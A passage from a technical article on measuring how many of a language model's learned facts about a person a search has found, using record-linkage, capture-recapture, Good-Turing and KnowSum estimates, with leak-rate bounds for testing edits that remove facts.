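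If the searcher in the example keeps only statements that use the entity's main name, they lose 10% of the matches before scoring. All four remaining patterns score above the lower threshold, so the rule rejects nothing. With a perfect reviewer, the searcher would measure a missed-match rate of zero among the remaining candidates, but the true rate would be 10%.

The same filter makes false matches look more common. Before filtering, the rule links about five of the 800 non-matches, or 0.64%. The filter leaves 40 non-matches, and the rule links about four of them, or 10.9%. The number of mistakes falls slightly, but the rate is 17 times as high because the filter has removed the easy non-matches. Murray (2016), in *Probabilistic Record Linkage and Deduplication after Indexing, Blocking, and Filtering*, explains that error rates estimated after blocking apply only to the remaining pairs, and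 that the number of false matches is usually the main concern.

Fellegi and Sunter correct the missed-match rate by adding the share of matches that blocking excluded but the rule would otherwise have linked or sent to review. In the example, this adds 6.5 percentage points to the original 3.5%, giving the true figure of 10%. The correction again relies on good estimates of m, including for candidates that the search never examined.

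Keeping every pair that passes at least one of several filters can prevent many of these losses. In Murray's example, one file lists Jane Calder and another lists Jane Kalder at the same postal code. Heather Porter appears in both files, but two digits of her postal code are swapped in one of them. Filtering by surname initial finds only Heather and filtering by postal code finds only Jane, so keeping pairs that pass either filter finds both.

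For the language model, keeping only statements that use the name or activate the cell would leave about 241 of the 1,000 candidates and lose only matches that the rule rejects anyway. Checking the cell requires running the model on every statement, so this filter saves less work than a text search.

Winkler measured the benefit of adding filters to a list of businesses that sell petroleum products, using 3,050 matches with similar names and addresses:

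| Filters used | Matches found | Other pairs kept |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1,460 | 727 |
| First two | 2,495 | 1,109 |
| First three | 2,908 | 1,233 |
| First four | 2,991 | 1,494 |
| All five | 3,007 | 5,857 |

The first filter alone found fewer than half of the matches. The fifth added only 16 matches that the first four had missed, along with 4,363 pairs that were not matches. These were the best filters out of several hundred, so a searcher's first choice could do much worse.

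Published studies seldom report how many matches blocking loses. Dasylva and Goussanou, in *Estimating the false negatives due to blocking in record linkage*, cite one exception, a list of 176,000 business records in which blocking lost an estimated 5.25% of the matches. Winkler uses "missed matches" only for matches lost to blocking, so a missed-match rate in that sense excludes matches that a rule examined and rejected. Estimating how many matches every filter missed requires a different method, capture-recapture, which uses the overlap between separate searches.

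### Neurons that serve several entities

Record linkage usually assumes that each record describes one person, so if record A matches B and B matches C, then A must also match C. This rule does not hold for neurons. In Qwen2.5-7B, "Japan" and "Empire of Japan" share a neuron, so applying the rule would merge the two entities.

When neither of two lists contains duplicates, each record can be limited to at most one match in the other list. The US census researcher Matthew Jaro chose the set of one-to-one links with the highest total weight and then applied the thresholds to those links. Winkler reports that one-to-one matching can greatly improve results, because once a wife's record has matched her own record in the other list, it cannot also match her husband's.

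A similar limit makes sense for many statements about namesakes. A statement about a birth in 1936 can describe Dick Hanley the swimmer or Dick Hanley the coach, but a searcher should not assign it to both. The limit would cause errors if applied to neurons. If the searcher assigned the shared neuron only to Japan, the list for the Empire of Japan would have a missed match. The limit would also cause errors with facts that connect two entities, such as Apple's ownership of Beats Music.

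It is better to score each pairing of a neuron or shared fact with an entity separately, and to allow matches with several entities. Fellegi and Sunter's weights permit this because each one applies to a single pair. But a match would then mean only that the neuron contributes to what the model has learned about the entity. The neuron may also contribute to facts about other entities, so editing it could damage those facts even if the search had no false matches.

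Assigning a loss to each outcome can account for that damage. In 1968, Benjamin Tepping proposed choosing the action with the lowest expected loss, and Binette and Steorts show that this amounts to adjusting the thresholds. Suppose that missing a neuron that belongs to the entity has a loss of 1, editing one that doesn't has a loss of 9, and correct decisions have a loss of 0. Editing then has the lower expected loss if the probability of a match is above 90%.

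Editing a shared neuron also affects the other entity, so even a correct match does some damage. If that damage has a weight of 0.5, editing is worthwhile only when the probability of a match is above about 95%, so the editor would leave alone a neuron with a 93% chance of belonging to the target. If the damage has the same weight as overlooking the neuron, editing it is never worthwhile, however certain the match.

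## Estimating what every search missed

Calculating a missed-match rate requires the true number of facts, which nobody knows for a real person. Two statistical methods estimate that number from the search results. Capture-recapture uses the overlap between separate searches, and Good-Turing estimation uses the number of facts that were found only once.

### Capture-recapture

Ecologists count fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, releasing them and checking how many fish in a second catch have marks. Facts on a list can take the place of marked fish. Suppose search A finds 60 facts about a person, search B finds 50, and 30 facts are on both lists. B found half of A's facts. If B also found half of all the facts, its 50 must be half of the total:

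estimated total = (facts found by A × facts found by B) / facts found by both = 60 × 50 / 30 = 100

The two lists contain 60 + 50 − 30 = 80 different facts, so coverage is about 80% and about 20 facts are still missing.

This formula tends to be too high when the overlap is small, and it fails completely when there is none. Chapman's correction adds 1 to each count and subtracts 1 at the end:

estimated total = (61 × 51) / 31 − 1 ≈ 99

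*Coverage of the national surveillance system for human Salmonella infections, Belgium, 2016-2020* uses the same correction to estimate how many cases two sources both missed. With counts this small, chance alone makes the estimate quite uncertain. The usual variance formula gives a 95% range of about 84 to 115 facts, so the true coverage could be from 70% to 95%.

### Searches that overlap too much

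WikiMem and MAGE could serve as searches A and B, but they are probably not independent. WikiMem starts from Wikidata and MAGE starts from whatever the model repeats, so both are likely to find the best-documented facts.

Suppose there are 100 facts to find about a person, and lists A (60 facts) and B (50 facts) share 45 instead of 30 because both depend on Wikipedia. The estimated total falls to 60 × 50 / 45, or about 67. Together the lists contain 65 different facts, so the searcher would report about 97% coverage when the true figure is 65%.

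A third search can expose the problem. Suppose search C uses old newspapers, is independent of A and B, and finds 40 of the 100 facts. It should find 40% of the 65 facts already listed, which is 26. Treating A and B as a single search then gives the right answer:

65 × 40 / 26 = 100

C also finds 14 new facts, although the estimate from A and B left room for only about two.

In this example, the searcher knows which two searches depend on each other, but usually that is uncertain and the searcher has to compare several models. Three searches divide the facts into eight groups, according to which searches found them, and only the size of the group that all three missed is unknown. *Population mortality before and during the COVID-19 epidemic in two Sudanese settings* used three lists of deaths from informants. It compared eight models, ranging from no dependence between lists to dependence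 between every pair, and averaged several of them. No such model can rule out that all three lists tend to miss the same deaths. If C also relied on Wikipedia, the estimate would again be too low.

The choice of model can affect the estimate more than chance does. *Regularization approaches in clinical biostatistics* describes two literature reviews for which researchers estimated the number of missing articles. One model gave 82 for the first review and 140 for the second, while another gave 127 and 188.

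### Errors that make the total too high

Some pairs of searches overlap too little, which makes the estimated total too high. For example, a search for "David Guetta" and a search for "Jack Back" would share few results, because a writer often uses only one of the names.

False matches have the same effect. If ten of A's 60 facts belong to a namesake and B found none of those ten, the estimate should have been 50 × 50 / 30, or about 83, instead of 100. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (Takamatsu, Murakami and colleagues, 2026) measured this error in a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis by comparing a simple text search with a complete index of which parts of the proof used which others. About 82% of the text search's results were correct, and the estimated total was 1.22 times the true one. With a better text search, 87% of results were correct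 and the estimate was 1.14 times the true total.

These ratios follow from the formula. If one list is complete and has C items, and the other has T items of which M are correct, the estimate is C × T / M. Dividing by C leaves T / M, which is 1 divided by the precision of the second list. The number of items that the text search missed does not affect the ratio.

The searcher also has to recognise when two lists contain the same fact. Overlooking six of the 30 shared facts because they are worded differently would raise the estimate from 100 to 125. *Estimating annual deaths from stroke in adults under 70 years of age* describes this problem in Sierra Leone, where variations in the spelling of names and in reported ages made it hard to match people across two sources. Since dependence usually lowers the estimate and missed matches raise it, a plausible total may result from large errors cancelling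 out.

### Two uses in the US census

The U.S. Census Bureau (2021) checks its census with an independent survey, matching the people interviewed to census records. According to *2020 Census Undercounts in Six States, Overcounts in Eight* (2022), the 2020 census undercounted Arkansas by 5.04% and overcounted Hawaii by 6.79%. Missed people and duplicates can cancel out in a population total. Similarly, a list with 20 missing facts and 20 false ones has the right length, so a searcher needs to estimate the number of missing facts and the number of false ones separately.

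In *Approximate String Comparator Search Strategies for Very Large Administrative Lists*, Winkler (2005) tested capture-recapture on a record-linkage problem with 606,411 known matches between the 2000 census and a check survey of about 750,000 people. Winkler used five blocking filters, which together missed 1,966 matches. One filter, for example, kept only pairs with the same postal code and first letter of the surname. Some of the hardest matches to find were children listed under different surnames, with no date of birth in one file and no street address in the other.

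The best-fitting model allowed for dependence between filters and estimated 4,540 missed matches, more than twice the known number. A different set of five filters gave 4,500 to 5,500. The standard error was at most about 413, so chance does not explain the gap. Part of the gap could be real matches that the reviewers never found, but Winkler could not establish this.

The estimate of coverage was still close, at 99.3% compared with the true 99.7%. Capture-recapture correctly showed that the filters had found nearly every match, but its estimate of how many they had missed was poor. A search for facts about one person would have far smaller counts and probably lower coverage. Dasylva and Goussanou consider the method impractical for large linkage projects because it requires manual review and some independent filters.

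### Good-Turing estimation

Good-Turing estimation needs only one search, as long as that search queries the model many times. The statistician I. J. Good published the method in 1953, building on his wartime codebreaking with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park (*Besting Good–Turing*, 2025).

Suppose a searcher collects n statements about a person, and each statement gives fact x with probability pₓ. The chance that x has not appeared after n statements is (1 − pₓ)ⁿ. The *missing mass* is the probability that the next statement gives a new fact, and its expected value is

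sum over all facts of pₓ(1 − pₓ)ⁿ

The chance that x appears exactly once is n × pₓ(1 − pₓ)ⁿ⁻¹, because any of the n statements could be the one that gives it. If f₁ is the number of facts that appear exactly once, the expected value of f₁ / n is

sum over all facts of pₓ(1 − pₓ)ⁿ⁻¹

The two sums differ only by a factor of (1 − pₓ) in each term, which is close to 1 for a rare fact. This gives the basic estimate:

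missing mass ≈ f₁ / n

coverage ≈ 1 − f₁ / n

If 200 statements contain 60 different facts and 20 of these appear only once, the Good-Turing estimate of the missing mass is 20 / 200, or 10%. *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (Lee and Böhme, 2024) cites a result that the average error of this estimate is at most 2 / (n + 1), where n is the number of statements, or about 1% here. Any single estimate can be further off. Lee and Böhme's own method, which searches for the best formula for each sample, had a mean squared error about 20% lower than Good-Turing's.

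Coverage of 90% means that about 90% of future statements will repeat a fact already on the list. The other 10% could come from ten facts with a probability of 1% each or from 1,000 facts with a probability of 0.01% each, so the searcher can't tell from coverage alone what share of the facts they have found.

*Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) applies this kind of estimate to the number of different meanings in a language model's answers. It calculates that ten answers will probably miss at least one meaning if there are more than four, with a few common and the rest increasingly rare.

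MAGE's filter discards anything that appears in only one of ten answers, so a searcher who made a Good-Turing estimate after filtering would find no facts that appeared once and would calculate coverage of 100%. The searcher has to count these facts in the unfiltered answers. But those answers also contain one-off inventions and rewordings that the searcher mistakes for new facts, and both make the missing mass look larger.

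### KnowSum

Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, extended this approach from the chance of a new item to the number of new items. Their method, KnowSum, has five steps:

1. Ask the model the same question many times.
2. Remove invalid answers by checking them against outside sources.
3. Group different names for the same item.
4. Count how many items appeared once, twice, three times and so on.
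5. Use these counts to estimate how many new items would appear with further questioning.

The last step asks what would happen if the searcher collected t times as many answers again. Suppose an item appears λ times on average in the original sample. The probability that it is missing from that sample but appears in the extra answers is

e^(−λ) × (1 − e^(−tλ))

Expanding the bracket as a series and adding up over all items gives an estimate that uses only the observed counts:

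t × n₁ − t² × n₂ + t³ × n₃ − …

where nₛ is the number of items that appeared exactly s times. When t is 1, the weights are 1, −1, 1 and so on. When t is 100, they are 100, −10,000 and 1,000,000, so a tiny change in the counts can change the answer enormously. The *smoothed Good-Turing estimator* reduces the weights and stops after k terms:

unseen items = h₁n₁ + h₂n₂ + … + hₖnₖ

hₛ = −(−t)ˢ × P(at least s successes in k trials)

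where each trial succeeds with probability 1 / (t + 1). With t at 100 and k at 6, the first three weights shrink to about 5.8, −14.3 and 19.0.

The *seen-knowledge ratio* is then

items seen / (items seen + estimated unseen items)

#### Results for theorems and diseases

Li and colleagues asked nine models for lists of mathematical theorems and human diseases. Each model received 30,000 requests for 20 theorems and 3,000 requests for 50 diseases. The table shows six of the models, with t set to 100.

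| Model | Theorems seen | Estimated total | Ratio | Diseases seen | Estimated total | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 702 | 1,189 | 0.59 | 589 | 1,096 | 0.54 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 868 | 1,064 | 0.82 | 523 | 706 | 0.74 |
| Llama 3 70B | 1,432 | 1,706 | 0.84 | 1,777 | 7,564 | 0.23 |
| Mistral 7B | 753 | 1,194 | 0.63 | 859 | 1,276 | 0.67 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 120 | 201 | 0.60 | 213 | 686 | 0.31 |
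| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100 | 515 | 0.19 | 298 | 306 | 0.97 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo named more theorems than GPT-4o but had a lower estimated total, because fewer of its theorems were rare. A model that produces a longer list has therefore not always learned more.

To check the estimator, Li and colleagues hid between half and three-quarters of the answers and predicted how many new theorems the hidden part contained. The predictions were close, but the check only covered values of t up to 3. The totals in the table use t = 100, and some of the paper's results at that setting are impossible. Mistral 7B had an estimated 1,723 diseases of particular body parts but only 1,276 diseases of all kinds. DeepSeek-V3 had an estimated 241 theorems but only 203 items in a broader category that includes theorems.

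A searcher could avoid such long extrapolations by estimating how many new facts would appear if the number of questions doubled, then asking the extra questions to check the estimate. KnowSum's second step, which removes false answers, would also need to change for a removal request, because Schrems's wrong date of birth has to stay on the list. That step should instead check whether each statement is about the right person.

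### Facts that no search in use can elicit

Both methods estimate only the number of facts that the searches could find. Suppose a model has learned 150 facts about a person, but neither search A nor search B can find 50 of them. If A finds 60 of the other 100, B finds 50 and they share 30, the estimated total is 100. Together the searches have found 80 facts, so the searcher would report coverage of 80%, when the true figure is 80 / 150, or 53%.

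Good-Turing has a similar limit. A thousand facts that each have a one-in-a-million chance of appearing add only 0.1% to the missing mass. The searcher could correctly estimate coverage at 99.9% and still have missed most of the facts.

*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) found evidence that models have knowledge that repeated questioning almost never brings out. The researchers asked three open models, with seven to nine billion weights, about 1,700 questions on topics such as spouses and record labels, and collected 1,000 answers to each. They also trained a simple classifier to judge from a model's hidden states whether an answer was correct. For 9% of the questions, the model never gave the correct answer, but when the researchers added it to the list, the classifier ranked it above every wrong answer. The share was 7.2% when they counted only the cases where the model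 also gave the correct answer a probability below 1%.

Some of these rankings may be due to chance, particularly when the model gave few different wrong answers. The classifier also needs somebody to supply the correct answer, so a searcher could use it to test a suspected fact but not to discover one that nobody has thought of.

### What a clean test shows

After an edit, a tester may ask 300 questions and get none of the removed facts. The true leak rate could still be above zero. If each question has a probability p of producing a leak, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper limit is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

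p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099, or about 1%

If n questions produce no leaks, the limit is roughly 3 / n, so lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 questions. A single leak in 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6%. Even a leak rate of 1% would mean about 10,000 leaks in a million similar questions.

The limit is valid only if the tester draws the questions at random and independently from a defined set. If the tester asks about 30 facts in ten wordings each, and all the wordings of a fact succeed or fail together, there are effectively only 30 independent questions, not 300, and the limit is nearly 10%. Questions the editor used to adjust the method don't count, because the method may work unusually well on them.

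The limit also applies only to the kind of question in that set. A clean test with direct English questions sets no limit for Chinese questions, reversed questions or retraining, and each of those needs its own sample. The test also sets no limit on how often somebody could succeed by deliberately looking for the questions most likely to cause a leak.

### What a coverage report should contain

A claim that a search was "80% complete" is hard to assess without knowing how the searcher arrived at it. An honest report would include at least the following, with invented figures here as examples:

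| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Model and scope | Model version, date, aliases, languages, and the rule for facts shared with other people |
| When a fact counts as held | The model gave it in at least one of eleven wordings |
| Results of each search | A found 60 facts, B found 50, and both found 30 |
| Estimated total | 99, with a 95% range of 84 to 115 if A and B are independent, plus the results of other models |
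| False matches | 5 of 50 randomly chosen facts on the list belonged to a namesake |
| Facts seen once | 20 in 200 statements, before filtering |
| Questions after the edit | No leaks in 300 direct English questions (upper limit 1%), and 4 in 100 Chinese questions (upper limit about 9%) |
| Tests not done | Retraining and reading the hidden states |

The searcher should also describe what the searches have in common, such as a reliance on Wikipedia, because the counts from A and B cannot show it. A public version should give only the counts, since listing the removed facts would disclose them again. An independent auditor could check the full list in private.
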